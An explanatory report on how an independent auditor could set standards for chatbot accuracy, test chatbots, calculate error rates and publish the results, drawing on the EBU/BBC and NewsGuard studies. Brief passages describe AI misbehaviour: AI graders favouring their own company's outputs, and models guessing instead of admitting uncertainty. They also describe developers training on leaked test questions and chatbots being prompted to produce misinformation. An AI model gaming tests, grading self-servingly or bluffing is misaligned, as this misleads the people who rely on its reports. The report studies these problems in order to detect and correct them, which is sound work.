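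The new project can presumably reuse the old draft, but EN 18286 was adopted more than five months after its enquiry ended, so a finished accuracy standard is very unlikely before 2027. It may also be of limited use to an accuracy auditor. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* summarises the draft and describes it as not specific to any sector. A standard that has to suit both exam marking and border control can hardly set a single error rate, so it will probably set out how companies should choose, measure and report accuracy. It would have legal force only for high-risk systems, which leaves out most of the questions people ask a general chatbot.

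### What NIST does differently

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance with its own staff, asks the public for comments and publishes the result for free. It doesn't need other countries to agree, and it has no power to make companies comply. Its 2024 profile of generative AI risks includes "confabulation", its term for false content that a system states with confidence. The profile suggests ways to manage confabulation but sets no limit on how much is acceptable.

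NIST's older speciality is measurement. For example, it sells jars of peanut butter whose contents it has carefully measured. A food laboratory can check its instruments by testing a sample and comparing the result with NIST's. A similar product for AI would be a set of chatbot answers that experts had already marked for accuracy. Any auditor could mark the same answers and see how often it disagreed with the experts.

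Kalkar and colleagues want measurement institutes such as NIST to study whether a test method can support the conclusions that evaluators draw from it. An evaluator may apply a method perfectly and still learn little if the method is poor. For instance, a quiz about capital cities could give very consistent scores without measuring the accuracy of a system's medical advice.

Companies are probably more willing to cooperate with NIST because it has no enforcement powers, so they risk less by sharing information. But NIST is part of the US government, and its priorities can change with the president. President Biden's order for it to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI is no longer in force. NIST also houses CAISI, which itself tests AI models, so NIST is not entirely independent of the evaluators whose methods it might check.

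### Audit standards boards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that a fixed standard will always fall behind AI. They give four main reasons:

- Committees often write standards before the systems they will apply to exist. ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained image features in less than a year.
- Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted.
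- People find new ways to use and misuse a model after its release.
- The technology around a model changes too. Early language models could not carry out projects with many steps, until programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together.

They add that developers may train on a published test, which makes its results misleading.

They therefore propose a permanent board that keeps revising the rules for audits. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed, would all have a say in the revisions. The board would require auditors to examine how a company builds and monitors its systems as well as the finished product, and to report failures that the company has since fixed. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous drug dose during an audit, the error would stay in the report even if the company corrected it the next day.

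Manheim and colleagues point to the boards that write accounting standards, FASB in the United States and the IASB internationally. Those boards decide how companies report profits and debts. Other bodies, such as the PCAOB for listed companies in the United States, write the rules for the auditors who check the accounts. An accuracy auditor needs both kinds of rule, one that defines a wrong answer and one that sets the procedure for finding wrong answers.

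The case for constantly revising a standard is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for factual reliability. A limit on wrong answers about drug doses doesn't depend on how a model works, so it could outlast many generations of models. Other rules would go out of date sooner. A standard written for chatbots that only produced text would have no rule for marking a wrong figure in a generated chart, or a false fact that an AI agent used to fill in a form. But frequent changes make it impossible to compare scores from different years. To preserve some comparability, a board could keep a core set of rules unchanged for several years and revise the rest annually.

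### Choosing who writes the standard

The three options compare as follows:

| Option | Speed | Legitimacy | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an outside standard | Immediate if a suitable one exists, otherwise years | High, because many countries and interests have approved it | Companies that can pay experts to sit on committees |
| Write its own | Weeks or months | Low at first, because the auditor sets the rules it applies | The auditor's funders, staff and favoured experts |
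| Have a separate board write it | Slow to set up, then months for each revision | High if its members are balanced and its work is public | Whoever appoints and pays the board |

Kalkar and colleagues favour a separate standards-setting body, which would define approved test methods, reporting templates and rules for handling uncertainty. Other industries divide the work differently. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who develops the audit, collects the evidence and judges it in nine American auditing systems. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. The study doesn't measure which arrangement works best, so it doesn't show whether separation is necessary.

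A new auditor should probably begin with its own short standard, which defines a wrong answer, a refusal and an unsupported source. With those definitions it can publish error rates, even before there is a pass mark. A separate board should set the pass marks later, and the auditor's founding rules should include a date for creating that board. Deciding that 3% of answers may be wrong, but not 4%, is a judgement about how much risk the public should accept, and an auditor that made it alone would be easy to attack. The board should set each pass mark before it sees the results, or companies will lobby for a figure just above their own error rate.

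The auditor can also adopt parts of outside standards as they come out. For example, it could use the test methods in ISO/IEC 23282 but keep its own rules on which claims to judge. This would make its work easier to compare with other people's, and it could use a good method without also accepting a weak pass mark.

### Signs that a standard has been softened

A standard can lose most of its force through small changes of wording. An accuracy standard might change like this between drafts:

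| Early draft | Later draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 3% of answers shall be wrong | The error rate shall be appropriate to the product's purpose | No product clearly fails |
| The company shall meet the limit in every language it offers | The company should consider performance in other languages | The requirement becomes optional |
| The auditor shall choose the questions | The company shall choose representative questions | The company can pick easy ones |
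| The product shall stop repeating a reported error within 14 days | The company shall have a procedure for reported errors | A process replaces a result |
| The auditor shall report refusals separately | Refusals shall count as correct answers | A chatbot that refuses everything scores 100% |

The first change is especially likely for the AI Act. Article 15 already requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to standards. If the standard also requires only an appropriate level, each company will in practice choose its own.

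The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards helps guard against such changes. Reviewers check whether the wording allows arbitrary choices, whether other people could reproduce the tests, and whether the requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. Every later draft in the table would fail at least one of these checks, except perhaps the last. A rule that counts refusals as correct is clear, reproducible and about the product, but still bad. Reviewers should therefore also work out what score a useless product would get.

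Some softening is justified. Kalkar and colleagues want requirements phased in as reliable methods develop, and want evaluators to admit when no such method exists. A board might reasonably drop a limit on misleading answers if trained graders could not agree on which answers were misleading. It should then give its evidence for doing so, name the research that would change its mind, and set a date to review the decision.

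Outsiders can check all this only if they can compare the drafts. CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participating bodies, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, since they sell the finished text. An accuracy auditor that gives its standard away has no such income to protect, so it can publish every draft and every comment, along with each commenter's employer or client.

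## Testing AI systems and calculating error rates

Once an accuracy auditor has a mandate and a standard, it can start testing. One round of tests has eight steps:

1. Draw questions from what people really ask.
2. Write the answer key.
3. Put the questions to each product in the way its users would.
4. Split the answers into separate claims.
5. Have two people grade each answer independently.
6. Settle their disagreements.
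7. Calculate the error rate and its margin of error.
8. Report the result with the conditions of the test.

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large test of AI products with the BBC. An auditor can learn how to carry out these steps from the test's strengths and faults.

### The EBU and BBC study

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They took 30 core questions from their audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked each question in a new chat, using the free versions with default settings. Some broadcasters added local questions, bringing the total to more than 3,000 answers.

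The answers were graded by 271 journalists who didn't know which product had produced them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, which means adding a slant that the cited source does not have. The ratings for each criterion were no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer against the facts on the day the product gave it, and project teams then rechecked every significant issue.

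In the 2,709 graded answers to the core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. Counting minor issues as well, 81% of answers had something wrong with them. The products differed widely:

| Share of answers with significant issues | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
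|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy, without quotations | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall, but the journalists found the fewest significant factual errors in its answers. When quotation errors were also counted, all four products had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. An auditor should publish separate rates for false statements and bad sourcing, because many readers would otherwise take Gemini's overall rate of 76% as a measure of how often it gets facts wrong.

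Many of the errors were basic. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third when asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first test to 37% of 237 in 2025, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with so few answers the margin of error on that change is about seven points, so accuracy may not have improved. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of three of the products, which makes the two rounds harder to compare.

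### Weaknesses in the study

One broadcaster found significant accuracy problems in 8% of answers and another in 40%. Each broadcaster graded about 120 core answers, so if the true rate were 20% everywhere, chance would put nearly all their results between 13% and 27%. Either the products were worse in some languages, or some journalists graded more strictly. The EBU briefed its graders with videos and worked examples, but accepts that differences in interpretation probably contributed.

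Language cannot explain all the variation. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the German international broadcaster DW, reports notable flaws in 53% of the answers its journalists checked, compared with the BBC's 37%. Both broadcasters worked in English, although the BBC's figure includes some local questions. If every English-language broadcaster had also graded the same 50 answers, the EBU could have measured how much stricter some were than others.

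The broadcasters also began each question with a request to use their own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Few people ask questions like that, and the request probably caused some of the sourcing errors. For example, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, so it answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Broadcasters that normally block AI products from their sites lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may have received different answers.

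The rechecks concentrated on answers that a journalist had already flagged. Rechecking those answers removes false alarms but does little to find errors the journalist missed, so it tends to lower the measured error rate. An auditor should also recheck a random sample of the answers that passed.

The graders' employers also had a stake in the result, because AI products use broadcasters' reporting and may take their audience. The study includes a call for publishers to have more control over their content, and the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. DW's director general responded to the findings by calling for creators to receive a fair share of the revenue from AI.

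The journalists may still have graded fairly, and many of the errors are easy for anyone to check. But hiding the products' names only stops a grader from favouring one product over another, and a journalist who dislikes AI can still grade all four harshly. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, which reviewed the BBC's first study, suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. An auditor could do both by employing graders with no stake in publishing and mixing some human-written answers in with the chatbots' answers. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* used expert graders to score eight chatbots in 15 countries, so a large international test does not have to depend on broadcasters.

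The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in covering an EBU appeal at a United Nations event. OpenAI had changed the model behind the free version of ChatGPT before the study came out.

### Choosing the questions

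The choice of questions can affect an error rate more than the choice of product. The EBU's graders found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Products did worst on fast-moving stories and complicated timelines.

To calculate a chatbot's overall error rate, an auditor needs to know how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose 80% of questions are about stable facts, on which the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and 20% are about breaking news, on which it is wrong 45% of the time. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 45% = 17%. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give 27.5%, unless the auditor weighted the results to match real use.

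Search records are a good first source of test questions, but people may ask a chatbot things they would never type into a search engine. Volunteers could share their chat histories to fill that gap. The auditor should also avoid choosing only questions that are easy to grade. The EBU favoured questions on which many broadcasters had published material, and it had to fix the list well in advance. As a result, its test left out obscure topics and the latest news, where errors may be more common.

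For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard picks ten claims that it knows to be false and asks each chatbot about each one in three ways. One prompt is a neutral question from an "innocent user," one is a "leading" question that assumes the claim is true and asks for more details, and one is from a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. This produces 30 responses per chatbot. A response that repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation.

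In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated the false claims they were tested on more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In August, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the loaded prompts by noting that some people come to chatbots with an agenda, but propagandists surely don't write a third of all questions. Writing a hoax on request also does a different kind of harm from misleading an innocent user, because the person asking for the hoax knows it is false. NewsGuard's rate measures how well chatbots resist known falsehoods, and is a poor guide to how often ordinary answers are wrong. An auditor could include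 a test like this, but should report results for the three kinds of prompt separately and keep them out of its main error rate.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing AI models, can be much larger. The ODI generated its 22,000 questions and answers synthetically. This costs little, but the questions reflect what the British government chose to publish, which may not be what worried people ask. The ODI found that large and small models could both do the job, but that high variance and "long tails" undermined trust. An average can hide a few very bad answers, so an auditor should publish the worst ones along with the error rate.

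Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in December 2026, measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time it is asked. A rival company's model got the best score, 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This is a much stricter test than asking each question once. If a model had a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and its mistakes were random, it would get ten attempts in a row right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The share of the top model's answers that are wrong can therefore be much lower than 7.6%. An auditor could publish both figures, because a person who asks once cares about the single-answer error rate, while a company that uses the same prompt thousands of times also needs consistency.

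### Writing the answer key

For each question, the answer key should contain a reference answer, the dates between which it is correct, the evidence for it, and other acceptable answers. The answer to "Who is the Pope?" changed in May 2025. "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", one of the questions that caused the most trouble in the EBU study, needs a range of figures and a rule on how old a figure can be. The key should also mark questions that nobody can answer yet, so that a chatbot gets credit for saying so.

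Two researchers should independently write the answer key before anyone sees a product's answers. If they read a fluent chatbot answer first, they may look for evidence that supports it.

Experts can make mistakes when they write answer keys. If a physicist makes a mistake in a reference calculation and a product gets it right, the graders will mark the correct answer as an error. This matters more as products improve. If 2% of the entries in a key are wrong, a perfect product will appear to make errors 2% of the time, and a product that is actually wrong 1% of the time will appear to be wrong about 3% of the time.

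The auditor should therefore recheck any question on which several products from different companies gave the same answer and were marked wrong. The shared answer may still be wrong, since the products may all repeat the same popular myth. The auditor must also recheck some questions that products appeared to get right. Otherwise it will find only the answer-key mistakes that raised the companies' error rates, and the corrected rates will be too low.

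### Asking questions as users do

The auditor should use ordinary accounts, the default settings and a new chat for each question. It should save every answer with its date and links. Testing through a developer interface, or API, is quicker because software can send thousands of questions, but the API may answer differently from the public product.

In a trial that Full Fact reported in August 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models through APIs. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect the typical ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them.

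The objections about access are fair, but Google's retest proves little. Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when many of the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find. In Full Fact's own trial, several chatbots gave corrected answers after its articles appeared, often citing them. An auditor would have to test both versions at the same time to find out whether the API or the delay caused the different results.

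Products from one company can also differ. Laughlin found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, behaved differently from Gemini. In the NPR and NewsGuard test, AI search summaries did worse than chatbots. NewsGuard says two people may also get different answers because of their subscription level, location, language and earlier conversations. An auditor can't test every combination, but it should use accounts in several places and keep everything else the same.

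The audit body should ask all the products each question at about the same time. If it tests ChatGPT on Monday and Gemini on Friday, a news event on Wednesday could change the correct answer and make one product seem less accurate than the other.

### Splitting and grading the answers

An answer may contain one claim or a dozen, so auditors can calculate the error rate per answer or per claim. If 100 answers contain five claims each and 20 of those answers have one wrong claim, the error rate is 20% per answer but 4% per claim, and a company would prefer to advertise the lower figure.

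The error rate per answer is closer to what users experience, but it penalises long answers. If each claim has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has an 18% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.96⁵), and one with ten claims has a 34% chance. A company could improve its score by shortening its answers, without making any claim more reliable. In the EBU study, Copilot gave the shortest answers and had the most problems with context. The auditor should publish the error rates per answer and per claim, along with the average number of claims per answer, and use the rate per answer as its main figure.

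Graders also need to know which errors count. The EBU sensibly distinguishes minor inaccuracies from those that could materially mislead, but graders can still disagree. When ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", the Spanish broadcaster's grader objected that the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Another grader might have accepted the wording. The auditor should collect such borderline cases, decide them once and give the decisions to every grader.

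The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) provides a ready-made list of error types, including invented facts, outdated information, events in the wrong order and facts applied too widely. ChatGPT made the last type of error when it gave the UK's number of bird flu cases, seven, as the total for the UK and Europe. Recording the type of each error helps a company find the cause, though it doesn't change the error rate.

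Two graders should mark each answer without seeing the product's name or each other's marks. The auditor should then publish how often they agreed, corrected for chance. If each grader marks 20% of answers as wrong, they will agree on 68% of answers by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. This is decent agreement, but weaker than the 90% figure alone would lead readers to think.

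When the graders disagree, a third person should read their reasons and decide. The body should keep the original marks on record, because they show where the method is weak. If most disagreements concern a few questions, the questions or the answer key are probably unclear. If one grader is involved in most of them, that grader probably needs more training.

### Correcting for graders' mistakes

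Even a careful process will miss some errors and flag some correct answers. If the auditor knows how often each happens, it can correct the total. Suppose graders catch 85% of wrong answers and wrongly flag 5% of correct ones. If they flag 20% of all answers, the true error rate is:

(0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.1875, or 18.75%

Suppose 300 of 1,600 answers are wrong. The graders catch 255 of the 300 and also flag 65 of the 1,300 correct answers. They flag 320 answers in total, or 20% of the 1,600.

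Here the graders' missed errors and false flags nearly cancel out, but they do not for a very accurate product. If only 1% of its answers are wrong, the same graders will flag 5.8%, and about 85% of the answers they flag will be correct. As products improve, preventing false flags becomes more important than catching the last few errors.

A second grader helps reduce both missed errors and correct answers wrongly flagged as errors. If two graders each miss 15% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 2%. Together they will flag more correct answers than one grader would, but the person who settles disagreements can clear most of those. In practice, graders often miss the same subtle errors, so the benefit is smaller.

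To measure how accurate its graders are, the auditor can mix in answers that it has already checked thoroughly, some with known errors. If graders catch 85% of errors, the auditor needs about 196 wrong answers to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the graders will look better than they are.

### Using AI to grade

The EBU needed 271 journalists for one round, and concluded that future evaluations should be quicker, more frequent and larger. AI graders are the obvious way to achieve that, because they can compare an answer with a key in seconds and aren't affected by fatigue. The money they save may determine whether a small auditor can afford to test every month.

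AI graders may favour some products over others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI was testing research tasks, where quality is partly a matter of judgement. Checking a date against an answer key leaves less room for preference, but a grader still has to decide whether an ambiguous sentence matches the key and whether an error is serious.

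A small bias in a grader can create a false ranking. Suppose products A and B are both wrong 20% of the time. An AI grader from A's maker catches 75% of A's errors and 90% of B's, and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers from each. It will flag 19% of A's answers and 22% of B's, so A will appear to be three percentage points more accurate.

The auditor can detect this by having models from several companies grade the same answers. If a model grades its own company's product more leniently than the other models do, it shouldn't grade that product. People should also grade a random sample of each product's answers, so that the auditor can measure and correct for the AI grader's mistakes on each product separately. Applying the same correction to every product would leave the false three-point lead in place.

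AI graders also need the answer key. Without it, a grader with outdated information about who is pope would approve the same mistake in the product. An AI model could reasonably act as one of the two graders and a person as the other, with a person settling every disagreement.

### How many answers are enough

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of answers. To measure an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs this many independent answers:

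n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For an error rate of 20% and a margin of two points, this is 3.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,537 answers. Halving the margin to one point would take four times as many.

But answers on the same topic are not independent. A chatbot that has a tax rule wrong will probably answer several questions about it incorrectly. With *m* answers per topic and a correlation of *r* between them, the auditor must multiply the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For ten answers per topic and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the auditor would need about 2,229 answers instead of 1,537, spread across 223 topics.

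The EBU had about 90 answers to each core question. If the correlation between answers to the same question was also 0.05, its 2,709 answers gave only about as much information as 500 independent ones. The margin of error on its 20% accuracy figure would then be about 3.5 points, rather than the 1.5 points it would be if all the answers were independent. Grading nine answers to each of 300 questions would have required about the same number of answers and reduced the margin to about 1.8 points. An auditor that wants a figure for news questions in general should therefore add questions before adding countries or repeats.

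It takes more answers to compare two products. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 20% and 17%, the auditor needs about 2,620 independent answers from each product:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,620

The audit body can compare two products with fewer questions if it asks both the same ones, since they often fail on the same hard questions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, about 1,840 shared questions are enough to detect a three-point difference in error rates. With a smaller test, the body should generally give products three points apart the same rank.

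NewsGuard's 30 prompts are far too few for a monthly ranking. For a chatbot that repeats false claims 28% of the time, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, even if all 30 responses are independent. NewsGuard kept individual scores private for a year, until it considered the data robust enough to publish. Even the average for all chatbots is uncertain. It fell from 35% in August 2025 to a little over 28% in January 2026, but each round used only ten claims, so an easier set of claims could explain the drop.

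### Scoring abstention

Two products with similar knowledge can have very different error rates if one of them abstains when unsure. Suppose each gets 100 questions:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 20 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 80 | 70 |
| Score if an error costs one point | 60 | 60 |
| Score if an error costs two points | 40 | 50 |

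Product A leads if the auditor counts only correct answers. The two products tie if the auditor subtracts one point for each error, and B leads if the auditor subtracts two. Of the questions each product answered, A got 20% wrong and B got 12.5% wrong.

The penalty also determines when a product should guess. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses *k* points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 67% for two and 90% for nine. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. OpenAI researchers cited by the EBU argue that tests without a penalty are one reason why language models guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

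NewsGuard (2025) found that the share of false chatbot responses nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, but its broader fail rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots improved overall therefore depends on how heavily falsehoods are penalized compared with refusals. If a debunk earns one point and a refusal earns none, the 2025 chatbots score higher only if repeating a falsehood loses less than about 0.82 points.

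No single penalty for wrong answers suits every subject. A wrong drug dose may do far more harm than a refusal, while a wrong football score hardly matters. The auditor should always publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply their own penalty. If it also publishes a ranking, it should fix the penalty for each subject beforehand and show how different penalties would change the ranking. It also needs a rule for hedged answers, such as "I'm not sure, but the dose is probably 50 mg". Counting these as abstentions would let a product hide its errors by adding the same doubt to every answer.

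### Leaks, updates and other faults in the data

Some problems appear only when the auditor compares products, topics and dates:

| Problem | Sign in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Several products give the same "wrong" answer, and the best products miss the question more often than the worst | Recheck the evidence and regrade every product |
| Leaked questions | One product does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | Base its rate on the new questions |
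| Silent product update | One product's results change on a particular day, across many topics | Report the periods before and after separately |
| News event | Every product's results change on one topic | Add a dated entry to the key |
| Change in grading | Every product's results change on every topic | Regrade saved answers from an earlier round |

Developers may train on leaked questions, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a product gets 8% of 500 old questions wrong but 17% of 500 new ones, while each rival's error rate is about the same on both sets. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the auditor has reason to suspect a leak. It can check by rewording the old questions, because a product that has memorised an answer may fail when the wording changes.

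A chatbot with web search can answer test questions correctly without having trained on them if the answer key is online. Full Fact published its questions and benchmark answers with its first report. That lets outsiders check its work, but chatbots could look up the answers if it reused the questions. An auditor should keep a set of held-out questions and add new ones every round, whatever it later releases. Even held-out questions are only partly secret, because the auditor has to enter them into the company's product. The company may keep a record of the questions, though not of the reference answers, so the auditor should use accounts that the company can't easily identify as the auditor's.

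Silent updates are harder to prevent. Companies can change a model, its instructions or its search tool without changing the product's name. The auditor can ask a small set of questions every day, as Full Fact did, to find out roughly when something changed. This will not show what changed, and 50 questions will miss small differences. If an update arrives in the middle of a round, the combined error rate would not describe either version of the product.

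### Reporting the result

A finding should give readers enough information to judge what the figure means. For an imaginary chatbot, it might read:

> We tested the free web version of Chatbot X in English, with default settings and search on, from UK accounts between 1 and 14 March 2027. We asked ten questions on each of 223 topics, which we chose in proportion to how often people search for them. Of the answers, 79% were right, 15% (with a margin of error of about two points) contained at least one materially wrong claim, and 6% were abstentions. Two graders marked every answer, and a third settled disagreements. In a check with known answers, this process caught 85% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers. Before we corrected for these grading mistakes, the error rate was 17%.

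The two-point margin covers only random variation in which topics and questions were chosen. It does not cover errors in the answer key, a poor match between searches and real chatbot use, or uncertainty about how often the graders make mistakes. The auditor can estimate the uncertainty about grading and widen the margin to include it. For the other two problems, it can only describe its checks and let outsiders repeat the test.

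## Publishing methods, findings and corrections

A company that dislikes its published error rate will ask how the auditor arrived at it. The auditor can best answer if it published its method before it had any results. Cochrane publishes its methods first, but two of its reviews still led to long disputes after publication.

### What Cochrane publishes, and when

A Cochrane team's protocol sets the rules for including studies and where the team will search for them. Cochrane also requires the team to plan at this stage how it will assess risk of bias, the chance that the way researchers ran a study pushed its result in one direction. The team may change its plan if something unexpected comes up, but it must justify the change and must not base it on the findings.

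The finished review reports all these judgements and grades the certainty of each main result. The grading system, GRADE, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five reasons to lower a grade. Each has an equivalent in an accuracy audit:

| Reason | In medicine | In an accuracy audit |
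|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they had | Graders knew which product they were marking |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree for no clear reason | Error rates differ widely between graders or countries |
| Indirectness | Trials studied different patients | The auditor used an API, or questions that few people ask |
| Imprecision | Too few patients | Too few topics |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable trials never came out | The auditor left some test rounds unpublished |

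The EBU found that 20% of chatbot answers had significant accuracy problems. As an estimate of what ordinary users get, an auditor might start by rating the certainty of this finding as high. The auditor would then lower it one level because results varied widely between broadcasters, and another because the chatbots were asked to use the broadcasters' own material, which is an unusual request. The final rating would be low. But the claim that three chatbots named the wrong pope deserves a high grade, because anyone with the saved answers can check it. The auditor should therefore grade each finding separately, not the study as a whole. Cochrane recommends that two people grade the certainty independently and then agree on any reductions.

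### A protocol for an accuracy audit

Without a protocol, an auditor can change a result by changing the rules afterwards. Suppose a chatbot gets 335 of 2,230 questions wrong, or 15.0%. The auditor then drops 60 questions as unclear, including 45 that the chatbot got wrong. Its error rate falls to 290 out of 2,170, or 13.4%. The 60 questions may have been unclear, but nobody can tell whether the auditor would have dropped them if the chatbot had got them right.

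A one-page protocol for the test of the imaginary Chatbot X might read:

> We published this plan on 1 February 2027. We will measure how often the free web version of Chatbot X gives UK users a materially wrong answer in English, with default settings and search on. We will choose 223 topics in proportion to how often people search for them and write ten questions on each, leaving out forecasts and opinions. Before testing starts, two researchers will independently write each reference answer, with its evidence and dates. We will ask each question once, in a new chat, in the first half of March. Two graders will mark each answer without knowing which product produced it, and a third will settle disagreements. Our main result will be the share of answers with at least one materially wrong claim, corrected for grading mistakes. We will label all other analyses as exploratory. We will drop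 a question only if the evidence does not support any reference answer, in which case we will drop it for every product and report the results with and without it. Two people will grade the certainty of the main result and explain every reduction. We will log every change to this plan, with its date and reason. We will publish on 14 April, whatever the result. The finding will expire after six months, or earlier if the company replaces the model.

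The sixth and ninth points follow Kalkar and colleagues, who want evaluators to record their plan before testing, justify any changes and report exploratory results separately.

The seventh point would prevent a problem that Hilda Bastian, one of Cochrane's founders, found in its review of masks. In *What a New Review Reveals About the Mask Effectiveness Debate*, on the blog Absolutely Maybe, she explains that the team counted a 2010 trial as randomised but left it out of a combined result because its randomisation was not "proper". The team did not report how much this changed the result. Another review, which kept the trial but also differed in other ways, found that masks reduced flu-like illness by 11%, compared with 5% in Cochrane's.

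Companies can learn from a public protocol that a test is coming, so the protocol should not contain the questions. The auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that holds the questions and answer key. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even a comma in the file produces a completely different code. If the auditor later shows the file to an inspector, the inspector can check it against the published hash to confirm that it is the original, but this does not show that the questions were fair.

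### Letting readers repeat the check

EFCSN requires its fact-checkers, when possible, to give readers all the evidence needed to replicate a check. They must present relevant evidence on both sides and name their sources unless doing so would endanger someone.

A chatbot's answers change, which makes an audit of it harder to replicate. The auditor should publish the saved answer, the reference answer and both graders' marks, so readers can at least repeat the grading. EFCSN encourages members to archive the claims they check for a similar reason.

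Its rules on mistakes would need few changes to suit an auditor. Members must correct every known error promptly, with a note in the same publication. If the error changes the conclusion, they must explain how the error happened and share the correction through the same channels as the original. They must also publish a record of past corrections and explain how they assess requests for new ones.

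After correcting a reference answer, an auditor should recalculate the error rate of every product, not just those of the company that complained. It should decide beforehand what counts as a substantial mistake, such as one that moves a product's error rate by half a percentage point or changes its place in a ranking. It should publicize the correction of such a mistake as prominently as the original result. If it announced the ranking at a press conference, a footnote on its website would not be enough.

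### Openness and secret questions

Held-out questions stop developers from training on the test, but critics then have to take the auditor's word that the questions were fair and the reference answers correct. The auditor has four main options:

| Option | What critics can check | What developers can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Full release with the results | Every question, reference answer and mark | They can train on everything before the next round |
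| Delayed release | The same, but months later | Nothing until the release, then everything |
| Public sample beside held-out questions | The grading in the sample | They can tune products to the sample's style and subjects |
| Inspection by a trusted outsider | Only the outsider's conclusions | Nothing, unless the outsider leaks questions |

Full release gives critics the most material to check. It is the best choice for a single study, whose questions won't be reused, but a standing auditor would have to write 2,230 new ones for every round. New questions also make it harder to tell whether a product has improved or the test has become easier.

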